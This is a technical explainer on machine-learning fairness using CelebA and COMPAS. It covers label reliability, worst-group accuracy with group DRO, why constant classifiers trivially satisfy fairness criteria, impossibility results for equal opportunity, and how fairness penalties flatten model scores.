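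### "Attractive" and "Male" as ground truth

The "Attractive" label can't be corrected in the same way, because it records some young annotators' opinions of a celebrity's photograph, not a fact. Park and He grouped the images by the bundle of attributes each one mostly shows, then estimated how often women and men in each bundle have the label. In the bundle that combines youth, makeup and smiling, about 75% of women and 28% of men have it. In the bundle that combines ageing, facial hair and a heavier build, 6% of women and 10% of men do. Women receive the label more often overall, but their rate falls more in the older-looking bundle. Park and He caution that this comparison is rough because few images of women fall in that bundle.

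A model can predict "Attractive" fairly well without seeing the face. Given only the other 39 labels, Park and He's classifier was 79% accurate, with an AUC of 0.88. This result contradicts *Server, server in the cloud*, which concluded that the label was largely independent of the others.

That earlier study also reported that a simple network could not learn "Attractive", reaching at most 51.5% accuracy, although it learned physical features "robustly": 97.8% for bald, 94.3% for chubby, 93.4% for goatee and 93.3% for rosy cheeks. But a network that gave every photograph the same answer would have scored about as well on these physical features, and about 51% on "Attractive". In the images from Wu and colleagues' duplicate pairs, 97.0% of people are not labelled "Bald", 93.0% not "Chubby", 93.6% not "Goatee" and 91.7% not "Rosy Cheeks". The network may have learned nothing about any of these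 features, but the study gives only accuracies, so it's impossible to be sure.

For the "Attractive" label, demographic parity would require a model to call men attractive as often as women. Equal opportunity would require it to recognize people whom annotators labelled attractive at the same rate for men and women. Nobody gains or loses anything if a model meets either criterion. *Fairness GAN* nevertheless treats the label as "an allocative decision just like a hiring decision". *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) constructs a hiring scenario in which a biased manager considers people "Qualified" if they are attractive or wear both lipstick and heavy makeup. The job itself requires a pointy nose, one of the attributes on which Wu and colleagues' annotators could not agree.

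An arbitrary label is good enough for testing whether an algorithm can close a gap, but much less useful for judging whether closing it justifies the lost accuracy. Accuracy here only measures agreement with the annotators, and five points of it have no obvious value to anyone.

The "Male" label is far more consistent, but Park and He point out that it also reflects how somebody classified a person from their appearance, not the person's sex or self-identified gender. Gender gaps on CelebA therefore compare people whom annotators took for men with people whom they took for women. There is no category for non-binary people, and little documentation of how annotators handled ambiguous cases.

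### Blond hair and the shortage of blond men

Researchers who study spurious correlations mostly use a different CelebA task, predicting whether someone has blond hair. They divide the images into four groups by hair colour and gender. The training counts below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives the same counts. The test counts come from *HSFM* (2026).

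| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, training images | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Not blond, training images | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| Base rate (share blond) | 24.2% | 2.0% | 14.9% |
| Accuracy of always answering "not blond" | 75.8% | 98.0% | 85.1% |
| Blond, test images | 2,480 | 180 | 2,660 |

Blond men make up less than 1% of the images. A classifier that always answers "not blond" is right for 85.1% of the training images and 86.7% of the test images. Its accuracy is 100% in the two non-blond groups and 0% in the two blond groups. Liu and colleagues' system reached 95% on this attribute, about eight points above the constant answer. Two of the older methods they compared it with scored 80% and 81%, below the constant answer.

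The counts also explain why an ordinary network does badly on blond men. Suppose a photograph is dim, and hair like that in the picture is ten times as likely on a blond person as on someone who isn't blond. Multiply the odds of being blond in each gender by ten:

- for a woman, 10 × 22,880/71,629 = 3.2, which is a 76% chance of being blond;
- for a man, 10 × 1,387/66,874 = 0.21, which is a 17% chance.

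With a threshold of one half, the classifier calls the woman blond and the man not blond on the same evidence. It would call a man blond only if his hair's appearance were 48 times as likely on a blond person as on someone who isn't blond, compared with about three times for a woman. This policy is right for a model that has to maximize average accuracy on celebrity photographs. The correlation between gender and hair colour is called spurious because a user who wants to know someone's hair colour doesn't want the answer to depend on their gender.

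The group of blond men may be smaller than the labels suggest. In Wu and colleagues' audit, 4.2% of the people labelled "Male" were not men, while the error rate in the other direction was 0.2%. At that rate, about 2,870 of the 68,261 "men" in the training set would be women. If they were blond as often as other women, they would make up about 690 of the 1,387 "blond men", or half the group. This is a guess based on 21 errors in a sample of 500, and mislabelled women may well be blond less often than others. Still, an error rate that hardly matters for men as a whole could make the labels unreliable for the small group on which the benchmark depends.

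### Group distributionally robust optimization

The usual score for this task is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever of the four groups the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the best-known method for raising it, *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO). Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, so blond men count for less than 1% of the total. Group DRO minimizes the average loss of the worst-off group:

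minimize over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), L₃(θ), L₄(θ)

where L₁ to L₄ are the average losses in the four groups. A method that always trained only on the worst group would jump back and forth between groups, so Sagawa and colleagues shift the emphasis gradually:

1. Give each group a weight, starting at 1/4.
2. Pick a group at random and draw a training image from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, then rescale all four weights so that they add up to 1.
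4. Change the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the image, taking a larger step if the group's weight is larger.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for blond men and 0.2 for each of the other three groups, and η is 0.1. If the losses stay the same while the method visits each group ten times, the weight of blond men rises from 25% to 67%. As the network improves on blond men, their loss drops, and another group's weight may grow faster than theirs. The method needs group labels only during training, because the finished network takes only the photograph as input.

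Sagawa and colleagues first trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with both objectives and the usual settings, and both versions classified 41.1% of blond men correctly. The networks were large enough to memorize the training set, including all the blond men in it, so they failed only on new photographs. Because every group's training loss was close to zero, group DRO had no high-loss group to prioritize.

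The solution was to prevent memorization by strongly penalizing large parameters or stopping after one pass through the data. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

| | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on parameters | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
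| One pass through the data | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Best settings from a search | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

A network that can't memorize the whole training set has to make some mistakes there too. Ordinary training concentrates those mistakes on blond men, because there are so few of them, while group DRO spreads the mistakes across groups.

In the last row, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 41 points and lowers average accuracy by two. The network classifies at least 74 more of the test set's 180 blond men correctly, but two points of average accuracy are about 400 images, so it makes at least 470 additional mistakes on other people. Whether that is worth it depends on how much more a mistake about a blond man matters than a mistake about anyone else, and for hair colour there's no real answer.

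Training with groups can improve worst-group accuracy even when the groups are not exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues also replaced "Male" with "Wearing Lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which split the training set into 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

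### Simple rebalancing and later results

Group DRO is now more a historical baseline than a frontier method, and simpler approaches soon came close to it. Idrissi and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which leaves 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the training set. A network trained on these images reached 85.6% worst-group accuracy, against 86.9% for group DRO in their own runs, a difference within the margin of error. Training was about seven times faster, averaged over four benchmarks. Keeping all the images but sampling the four groups equally often gave 84.3%. Balancing only blond against not blond, which needs no gender labels in training, gave 82.9%.

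More surprisingly, ordinary training reached 79.7% in their experiments, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had reported 47.8% for the same task and type of network. Both teams picked their models by worst-group accuracy on the validation images, but Idrissi and colleagues tried a wider range of training settings. Much of the apparent advantage of group DRO over ordinary training may therefore come from how carefully researchers tuned the baseline. Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell by an average of 15.6 points across the four benchmarks.

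They ended by asking whether such benchmarks represent a real problem, and whether there is any room to beat simple balancing. Results since then suggest there is a little room, but not much:

| | Year | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues | 2019 | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Cutting groups to equal size, Idrissi and colleagues | 2021 | 85.6% | not given |
| Best of 22 methods in a comparison | 2024 | 87.8% | not given |
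| Vision-language model without training on the task | 2026 | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Group DRO, new runs | 2026 | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| CHORD, no gender labels in training | 2026 | 89.1% | 90.8% |

The comparison of 22 methods comes from *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* by Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024). The new group DRO figures come from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) presents CHORD, whose main advance is that it matches group DRO without using gender labels during training. The paper reports 47.2% for ordinary training, again far below what Idrissi and colleagues achieved five years earlier.

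The vision-language result comes from *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026). Vision-language models learn from captioned pictures and can classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions. The model gets at least 85% right in all four groups, while always answering "not blond" gets every blond person wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference, because it is 86.5% for the model and 86.7% for the constant answer.

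Differences of one or two points at the top of this table mean very little. The test set has only 180 blond men, so each photograph changes the accuracy by 0.56 points, more than the gap between 88.9% and 89.3%. An accuracy of 89% on 180 images has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 84% to 94%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because CelebA has around 20 photographs per celebrity and the 180 images may show far fewer than 180 men. If 7% of images labeled "blond" have a duplicate without that label, some of the 11% of predictions counted as mistakes are probably correct.

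CelebA did reasonably well on three tests that Bell and colleagues applied to benchmarks for spurious correlations: whether ordinary training fails on some groups, whether the benchmark separates good methods from bad ones, and whether it ranks methods much as benchmarks of similar difficulty do. They also measured how much a spurious correlation contributes to a task's difficulty, by comparing how well a group-balanced network and an ordinary one predict the worst group. CelebA had the highest value of the benchmarks they compared. But its results correlated only mildly with those on Waterbirds, a popular benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so a method that works for blond men may not be the best choice elsewhere. The CelebA task also has only one known spurious attribute. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) pairs CelebA with UrbanCars,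 a set of composite images with two misleading cues each, which it describes as much more challenging.

### Worst-group accuracy and parity reward different classifiers

Papers on spurious correlations and papers on group fairness often use the same photographs and the same "Male" label, but their scores can point in opposite directions. Compare three classifiers on the blond-hair task, using the base rates from the training set:

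| | Always "not blond" | Coin toss | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 85.1% | 50% | 100% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant classifier gets a perfect score on all three fairness criteria but a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because the groups combine hair colour with gender and any constant answer is wrong for everyone in two of the four groups. A coin toss, which scores 50%, is a more useful baseline. A model with higher worst-group accuracy must call blond people blond more often than it does others, among both women and men, so its predictions can't be uniform within either gender. Ordinary training with the usual settings falls below this baseline, with 41% accuracy on blond men.

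High worst-group accuracy also limits the equalized odds gap. If a classifier is at least 88.9% accurate in every group, both true positive rates lie between 88.9% and 100%, so they differ by at most 11.1 points. The false positive rates also differ by at most 11.1 points.

Demographic parity is another matter. Let a be the worst-group accuracy, and let p and q be the base rates for women and men. The classifier calls at least p × a of the women blond. It calls at most q + (1 − q) × (1 − a) of the men blond, which would be all the blond men plus the largest permitted share of the others. For the two positive rates to be equal, the first quantity can't exceed the second:

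p × a ≤ q + (1 − q) × (1 − a), which rearranges to a ≤ 1/(1 + p − q)

With p = 0.242 and q = 0.020, the limit is 0.82, so any classifier that satisfies demographic parity exactly on this data misclassifies at least 18% of some group. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 88.9% is above that limit, so a fairness penalty that equalized its positive rates would have to lower that accuracy.

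## Why does a constant prediction count as fair, and when is it the most accurate fair choice?

A classifier that always predicts "not blond" has no gap between groups under demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, and neither does any other constant classifier on any dataset.

### A short proof

Suppose a classifier says yes with a fixed probability c, whatever the case. If c = 0 it always says no, if c = 1 it always says yes, and if c = 0.5 it tosses a coin. Since the answer depends on nothing in the record, knowing someone's group or true label doesn't change the chance of a yes:

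P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = y) = c, for every group g and label y

Setting y = 1 gives the true positive rate and setting y = 0 gives the false positive rate. Both equal c in every group, so the equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps are c − c = 0. For a group with base rate p, the positive rate is p × c + (1 − p) × c = c. This doesn't depend on p, so the demographic parity gap is also zero.

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, 2022) lists "always constant or completely random" predictors as one way to meet demographic parity and equalized odds together. A classifier that always predicts "no" has a gap of exactly zero between groups on any test set, which even a very good classifier will rarely match. A coin toss has zero gap only on average. On CelebA's 180 blond men, its true positive rate would typically differ from 50% by three or four percentage points.

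*Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (Finocchiaro, 2023) calls predicting yes for everyone, or no for everyone, "universally fair" under demographic parity, because both minimize the penalty for every possible population. So if a constant prediction is the most accurate choice, it remains the best choice with the penalty added. The harder case is a population where another classifier is more accurate than the constant, but the constant becomes the better choice once the penalty is added.

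### Predictive parity is the exception

Constant classifiers do badly on predictive parity, which compares positive predictive values (the share of positive predictions that are correct) across groups. In the apprenticeship example, where half of group A and a quarter of group B would finish, accepting everyone gives a positive predictive value of 50% in A and 25% in B. So does accepting people by coin toss. Rejecting everyone gives 0/0 in both groups, which is undefined, but software that replaces 0/0 with 0 without warning would report a gap of zero.

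Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use a stricter version of predictive parity that also compares the share of people labelled *negative* who are actually positive. They define it only for classifiers that give both answers. A related criterion, *sufficiency*, also applies to constant classifiers. It requires that, among people with the same predicted label, the share who are actually positive be the same in every group, and it skips any combination of label and group that contains nobody. If the firm rejects everyone, these shares are the groups' base rates, 50% and 25%, so the classifier fails. A constant prediction satisfies sufficiency only when the base rates are equal.

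Sufficiency has its own degenerate solution. If the firm accepts everyone in A and no one in B, neither label contains people from both groups, so there is nothing to compare and the classifier passes, even though its demographic parity gap is 1, the largest possible. Sufficiency can also have useful solutions. Benger and Ligett treated COMPAS scores as equally well calibrated for both races and looked for the most accurate classifier that satisfies sufficiency. It flags every Black defendant who scores 5 or more, but it has to randomize for white defendants, for whom the nearest simple rule is a cutoff of 6.

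### Perfect prediction passes too

A constant prediction has a zero gap between groups, but it isn't always the most accurate fair classifier. If the recorded features determine the label exactly, a perfect classifier exists. Its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group, so it satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) gives this as an advantage of equalized odds over demographic parity, which rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about equalized odds.

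Features rarely determine labels, though. Two defendants can have the same age, charge and criminal record, yet only one is rearrested. Even copies of the same CelebA photograph can have different labels. The most anyone can know about a case is q, the probability that its label is positive given all the recorded features, including group. The most accurate classifier, called the *Bayes classifier*, predicts a positive label when q is above 1/2. It can badly violate equal opportunity.

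*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple family of examples. Let q, the probability that a person is truly positive given their features, be above 1/2 for everyone in one group and below 1/2 for everyone in the other. The Bayes classifier accepts everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, so its equal opportunity gap is 1. Accepting each person with probability q instead of applying a cutoff doesn't close the gap, because truly positive people in the first group still have a better than even chance of being accepted, while those in the second have a worse than even chance.

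### When fairness leaves only the constant

How much accuracy does equal opportunity cost in such populations? It can cost all of the advantage over a constant answer. An extreme case, with invented numbers, shows why. Two groups are equally large, 60% of the first and 10% of the second are positive, and the features say nothing more about anyone. Without a fairness requirement, the best classifier says yes to the first group and no to the second, and is right 75% of the time. Since the features carry no information within a group, each group's true positive rate is just the share of the group that gets a yes. Equal opportunity makes that share, r, the same in both:

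accuracy = ½ × (0.4 + 0.2r) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.8r) = 0.65 − 0.3r

The best choice is r = 0, which rejects everyone and is right 65% of the time.

Pinzón and colleagues proved that a constant classifier can be the most accurate fair choice even when the features are informative. For almost any set of at least two possible feature values, there is a population in which every combination of features, group and label occurs, but no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity, even a randomized one, is more accurate than the best constant one. Cummings and colleagues, and Agarwal, had earlier reached similar conclusions for classifiers that also guarantee differential privacy, meaning that no single person's record has much influence on the trained model. The new theorem doesn't need the privacy condition.

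The proof divides the population into three blocks. Block 1 is the part of group 0 whose members are less than 50% likely to be positive. Block 2 is the rest of group 0, and block 3 is all of group 1. Members of both these blocks are more than 50% likely to be positive. Block j makes up a share Pⱼ of the population, and its members are positive with probability Qⱼ.

Start by accepting everyone, and suppose that this is the better of the two constant answers. The obvious improvement is to reject block 1, which raises accuracy by P₁ × (1 − 2Q₁). But it also rejects some of group 0's true positives, namely the share

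s = P₁Q₁ / (P₁Q₁ + P₂Q₂)

Equal opportunity now requires group 1 to lose the same share of its true positives. Everyone in group 1 has the same chance of being positive, so the only way to do this is to reject a share s of the whole group, good prospects included. This lowers accuracy by s × P₃ × (2Q₃ − 1). The constant answer wins if the loss is larger than the gain:

s × P₃ × (2Q₃ − 1) > P₁ × (1 − 2Q₁)

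Accuracy changes in a straight line between the two options, so rejecting only part of block 1 is never more accurate than the better of the two. Pinzón and colleagues also show that every other classifier satisfying equal opportunity is at most as accurate as some point on that line.

The paper gives a way to generate such populations at random. In one of them, the three blocks hold about 13%, 10% and 77% of the population, and their members are positive with probability 0.27, 0.86 and 0.89, respectively. Accepting everyone is right 80.6% of the time. Rejecting block 1 would raise accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, but group 0 would lose about 30% of its true positives, and matching that loss in group 1 would lower accuracy by 18.3 points.

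### The region of possible classifiers

The theorem also has a geometric form. Plot every possible classifier for a given population as a point, with its error rate on the horizontal axis and its equal opportunity gap on the vertical axis. Keep the sign of the gap, so that it is positive when group 1 has the higher true positive rate. Pinzón and colleagues proved three things about the region these points fill when the features take finitely many values:

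- It is a convex polygon. Choosing between two classifiers by lot gives any point on the line between them.
- Its corners are classifiers that don't randomize.
- It is symmetric about the point with 50% error and zero gap, since reversing all of a classifier's answers turns an error of 30% into 70% and flips the sign of the gap.

Classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity, including the two constant ones, lie on the horizontal axis. A useful fair classifier exists only if the polygon includes points on the axis to the left of the better constant. When it doesn't, every classifier that beats the constant favours the same group, because if two of them favoured opposite groups, the line between them would cross the axis at a fair classifier that also beat the constant.

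### The four-cell example

Pinzón and colleagues give a small example with one yes-or-no feature x and two groups. The table scales it to 160 people.

| | People | Truly positive | Chance of being positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, x = 0 | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| Group 0, x = 1 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Group 1, x = 0 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Group 1, x = 1 | 40 | 32 | 80% |

The Bayes classifier predicts no for the first cell and yes for the other three. It is correct for 33 people in the first cell and 15 + 30 + 32 in the others, or 110 of 160 (68.75%). Its true positive rate is 15/42, about 36%, in group 0 and 100% in group 1. Predicting yes for everyone is correct for 104 people, or 65%.

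To find the best fair classifier, fix a true positive rate r for both groups and ask how many people a classifier can get right. Within each group, the most accurate way to reach r is to accept people from the cell with the higher chance first, then move to the other cell. The results are:

| True positive rate in both groups | Right in group 0 | Right in group 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (everyone no) | 38 | 18 | 35% |
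| 36% | 48 | 34.6 | 51.6% |
| 52% | 46.5 | 42 | 55.3% |
| 100% (everyone yes) | 42 | 62 | 65% |

The fractions are averages over random choices. Accuracy rises linearly from each row to the next, so no rate in between gives more than 65% accuracy. The classifier in the 36% row keeps the Bayes classifier's decisions for group 0 and accepts fewer people in group 1 so that the rates match. Compared with accepting everyone, it classifies six more people correctly in group 0 but about 27 fewer in group 1.

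Allowing a little unfairness barely improves accuracy here. With a permitted gap of five points, the best classifier is right 65.3% of the time, because the full 3.75-point improvement in accuracy requires a gap of 64 points.

Equalized odds includes equal opportunity, so the constant answer is also the most accurate choice under equalized odds. In this example, the main result also extends to demographic parity, although Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues write in *On the Impossibility of Non-trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints*, the 2022 conference version of their paper, that they believe their results don't. Suppose a classifier accepts the same share of each group, again starting with the better cell. Each additional person accepted from the worse cell in group 0 lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.1, but the matching person in group 1 raises it by at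 least 0.5. Accuracy therefore increases with the share accepted, and accepting everyone is again the most accurate choice.

### A condition that rules this out

Pinzón and colleagues also show that a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and be more accurate than a constant prediction whenever each group contains some people with q above 1/2 and some with q below 1/2. The four-cell example doesn't meet this condition because everyone in group 1 has at least a 75% chance of being positive.

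The proof constructs a fair classifier that is more accurate than the better constant. If that constant is "everyone no", the new classifier accepts a small fraction of the people with q above 1/2 in each group. Accuracy rises because each of these acceptances is more likely right than wrong. The two fractions can be as small as necessary, so they can always be adjusted until the true positive rates match. If "everyone yes" is the better constant, the new classifier rejects small fractions of the people with q below 1/2 instead. Each case uses only half of the condition. When most labels are negative, each group only needs some people who are more likely positive than not.

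The condition guarantees that a fair classifier can be non-trivial, but that classifier may beat the constant by too little to be useful. Whether the condition holds also depends on which features the dataset records. If another question had identified some members of group 1 whose chance was below one half, a fair classifier could have beaten 65% in the same population. A constant prediction can therefore be the best fair choice because a dataset has too few informative columns.

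The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The 2021 paper left open exactly when equal opportunity and non-trivial accuracy are compatible, and *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2024) gives the full characterization. Another question from the earlier versions was whether a population has to be unfair in some sense before equal opportunity can force a constant prediction. The sufficient condition partly answers this. In any population that meets it, at least one group has either no members with a better-than-even chance of a positive label, given their features, or no members with a worse-than-even chance.

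### Are COMPAS and CelebA populations of this kind?

The theorem shows that such populations exist, not that either benchmark is one. Published counts are enough to check some cases.

On ProPublica's two-year COMPAS file, a constant prediction is not the most accurate fair choice. The tool's own flags (scores of 5 or more) can be made to satisfy equalized odds by randomly removing about 15% of the flags on Black defendants and randomly flagging about 19% of the unflagged white defendants. Both groups then have a true positive rate of about 62% and a false positive rate of about 38%. The adjusted flags are right about 62% of the time, compared with 53% for the best constant prediction. This adjustment serves only as a proof, because no court should flag people at random.

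The result is different in Barenstein's corrected file, where the margin over a constant prediction is much smaller. The same kind of adjustment is right 61.7% of the time, while predicting "no rearrest" for every Black and white defendant is right 62.3% of the time. No other random adjustment of the flags by race does better, so predicting "no rearrest" for everyone is the most accurate way to satisfy equalized odds for someone who knows only a defendant's race and whether the tool flagged them. Under equal opportunity alone, a classifier can still be almost two percentage points more accurate than the constant. These figures come from rounded rates and a single cutoff. The full ten-point score, or a model with more features, would probably identify some people in both groups who are more likely than not to be rearrested, which would make a more accurate fair classifier possible.

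Pinzón and colleagues also cite a 2018 analysis of COMPAS by Corbett-Davies and Goel, who found that requiring false positive rates to be both equal and low forces almost random decisions about Black defendants.

On CelebA's blond-hair task, always answering "not blond" is clearly not the most accurate fair choice. Sagawa and colleagues' best group DRO network has true positive rates for women and men that differ by at most 11.1 points. Randomly changing some "blond" answers to "not blond" for the gender with the higher rate would close the gap. At worst, this would lose 275 correct answers about blond women, or 1.4 points of average accuracy. The resulting classifier would satisfy equal opportunity on the test set with at least 91.5% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the constant prediction. If a network trained for equal opportunity on this task calls nobody blond, the cause is the training,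 since a fair classifier nearly five points more accurate was available.

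## How does a fairness penalty flatten a model's predictions?

Fairness training usually penalizes the gap between the groups' average scores, because the gap in their yes-or-no decisions gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The gap in averages also shrinks when all scores move closer together, so a model can lower its penalty by making its scores less informative about everyone.

### From decisions to averages

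Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) introduced one of the most widely used surrogates in *Fairness Constraints*. They wanted classifiers to satisfy the 80% rule, a US guideline under which one group's positive rate should be at least 80% of the other's, but they needed a surrogate because that ratio depends on yes-or-no decisions.

Their surrogate uses the raw output, a number of any size that a model computes before squeezing it into a score between 0 and 1. A raw output of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5, and large positive or negative outputs correspond to scores near 1 or 0. Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance between raw output and group membership. If group 1 makes up a share s of the people, and everyone else is in group 0, the covariance equals

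s × (1 − s) × (average output in group 1 − average output in group 0)

so it is zero exactly when both groups have the same average output.

Other surrogates pass the raw output through a function before averaging. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) compare several in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, including one that uses the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns raw outputs into scores. This surrogate is the gap in average scores between groups.

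### The shortcut

Suppose a model gives ten people the following invented scores. Assume the scores are calibrated, so that someone with a score of 0.75 has a 75% chance of being truly positive.

- Group A: 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 (average 0.55)
- Group B: 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 (average 0.35)

The overall mean score is 0.45. If every score's distance from that mean is multiplied by a factor k between 0 and 1, each person's new score is 0.45 + k × (old score − 0.45). The gap between the groups' average scores shrinks by the same factor.

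| k | Range of scores | Gap in average scores | "Yes" in A | "Yes" in B | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 to 0.75 | 0.20 | 60% | 20% | 68% |
| 1/2 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 60% | 20% | 68% |
| 1/4 | 0.375 to 0.525 | 0.05 | 40% | 0% | 64% |
| 1/8 | 0.41 to 0.49 | 0.025 | 0% | 0% | 55% |

Halving the distances changes no decisions. At k = 1/4, the surrogate has fallen by three quarters, but the gap in positive rates is still 40 points, and nobody in B gets a "yes" any more. Once k falls below 1/6, even the highest score is under 0.5, so everyone gets "no".

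The model still ranks people in the same order, so its AUC is unchanged. At k = 1/8, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.46 restores all the original decisions and the 68% accuracy. It also restores the 40-point gap, because shrinking only moved the scores relative to the threshold and didn't change how the groups compare.

Calibrated scores average to the base rate, so when the penalty flattens them toward that average, the model predicts the more common label for everyone. Its accuracy then falls to the trivial accuracy, which is what a classifier gets by always predicting that label. The base rate and starting accuracy in this example are close to those given earlier for a logistic regression on the COMPAS data.

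### How large a penalty does it take?

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose training measures loss as the squared difference between the score and the true label, starts from calibrated scores, and can do nothing but shrink them. Let V be the variance of the original scores and g the original gap between the groups' average scores. Shrinking by k moves each score by (1 − k) times its distance from the mean, which adds (1 − k)² × V to the average loss. The errors in the original scores don't interact with this change, because calibrated scores are right on average at every level. With a penalty on the size of the gap, training minimizes

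(1 − k)² × V + λ × k × g

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives −2(1 − k)V + λg = 0, so

k = 1 − λg/(2V)

The scores are completely flat at λ = 2V/g. They stay flat at higher weights, since a negative k would reverse the ranking and open a gap in the other direction.

In the example, V = 0.04 and g = 0.2, so the predictions flatten completely at λ = 0.4. The labels collapse earlier, at λ = 1/3, where k reaches 1/6. At weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, accuracy is 68%, 68%, 68%, 64% and 55%. The gap in positive rates is 40 points at the first four weights and zero at the last. The toy example by Ramirez and colleagues has the same all-or-nothing response to λ.

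Other forms of fairness training allow the same shortcut. If the penalty is λ times the *squared* gap, the solution is k = V/(V + λg²). This k never reaches zero, but in the example it still falls below 1/6 once λ exceeds 5. A constraint that limits the gap in average scores to ε gives k = ε/g, so with any limit below about 0.033, the model predicts "no" for everyone.

### A cheaper way to close the gap

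Lowering every score in A by 0.1 and raising every score in B by 0.1 makes the averages equal while adding less loss than flattening does. For two groups of equal size, this shift adds (g/2)² = g²/4 = 0.01 to the squared loss, compared with 0.04 for complete flattening. (If one group is larger, the common average that adds the least loss is closer to that group's original average.) After the shift, 40% of each group in the example gets a "yes", and expected accuracy is 66%, only two points below the original.

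A model that can shift each group's predictions separately closes the gap completely at λ = g/2 = 0.1, a quarter of the weight that flattens the other model. Raising the weight further changes nothing because there is no gap left to penalize. Full flattening is therefore a sign that a model can't separate group information from useful information.

In the extreme case, a model has only one feature, such as the number of past arrests, from which to predict rearrest. Training can raise or lower that feature's weight, and lowering it flattens the scores for everyone. A model with more features may have some that indicate group but barely help predict the label, and it can use those to offset the gap between groups.

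How much this helps depends on how well the features predict group. Suppose the scores are a weighted sum of the features, the groups are equally large, and the model has no direct access to group membership. Let R² be the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain in a linear regression. The cheapest adjustment subtracts a multiple of the features' best linear guess of the group, and it adds

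g²/(4R²)

to the squared loss. If the features identify the group perfectly, R² is 1 and the cost is 0.01, as before. If they reveal no more about the group than the scores themselves do, R² is 0.25 in the example and the cost is 0.04, the same as flattening. Removing the group column, or features that stand in for it, can thus make flattening more likely if the scores still differ between groups. There are good reasons to remove it anyway. Zafar and colleagues keep group membership out of the decision because using it would mean treating people differently on account of their race or gender.

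Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) report a result that fits this account in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. They trained several kinds of fair classifier on the census dataset Adult, using nine features and leaving out gender. Every method that achieved demographic parity between men and women ended up close to the constant classifier. The paper reports errors and fairness gaps but not the spread of the scores, so shrinkage is a plausible but unproven explanation.

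This simplified calculation uses squared loss, while most classifiers train on log loss. It also ignores that large networks can sometimes incur no penalty by fitting the training data. The penalty weight at which flattening starts will differ in practice, but the trade-off between the spread of predictions and the gap between groups remains.

### Surrogates that unfair models satisfy

A model can also satisfy the surrogate without becoming fair or flat. Lohaus and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every raw output doesn't change the difference between the groups' averages, but it can change who crosses the threshold. In the example, both groups' adjusted scores average 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the same share of each group gets a "yes", but at a threshold of 0.45, 60% of A and 40% of B do.

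They measured the mismatch on CelebA by predicting "Smiling" from 38 of the other labels, with gender as the sensitive attribute. These are their results for linear models on test data:

| | Gap in average outputs | Gap in positive rates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.51 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Covariance constraint | 0.02 | 0.21 | 16% |
| SearchFair | 0.42 | 0.02 | 19% |
| Constant classifier | not given | 0 | 48% |

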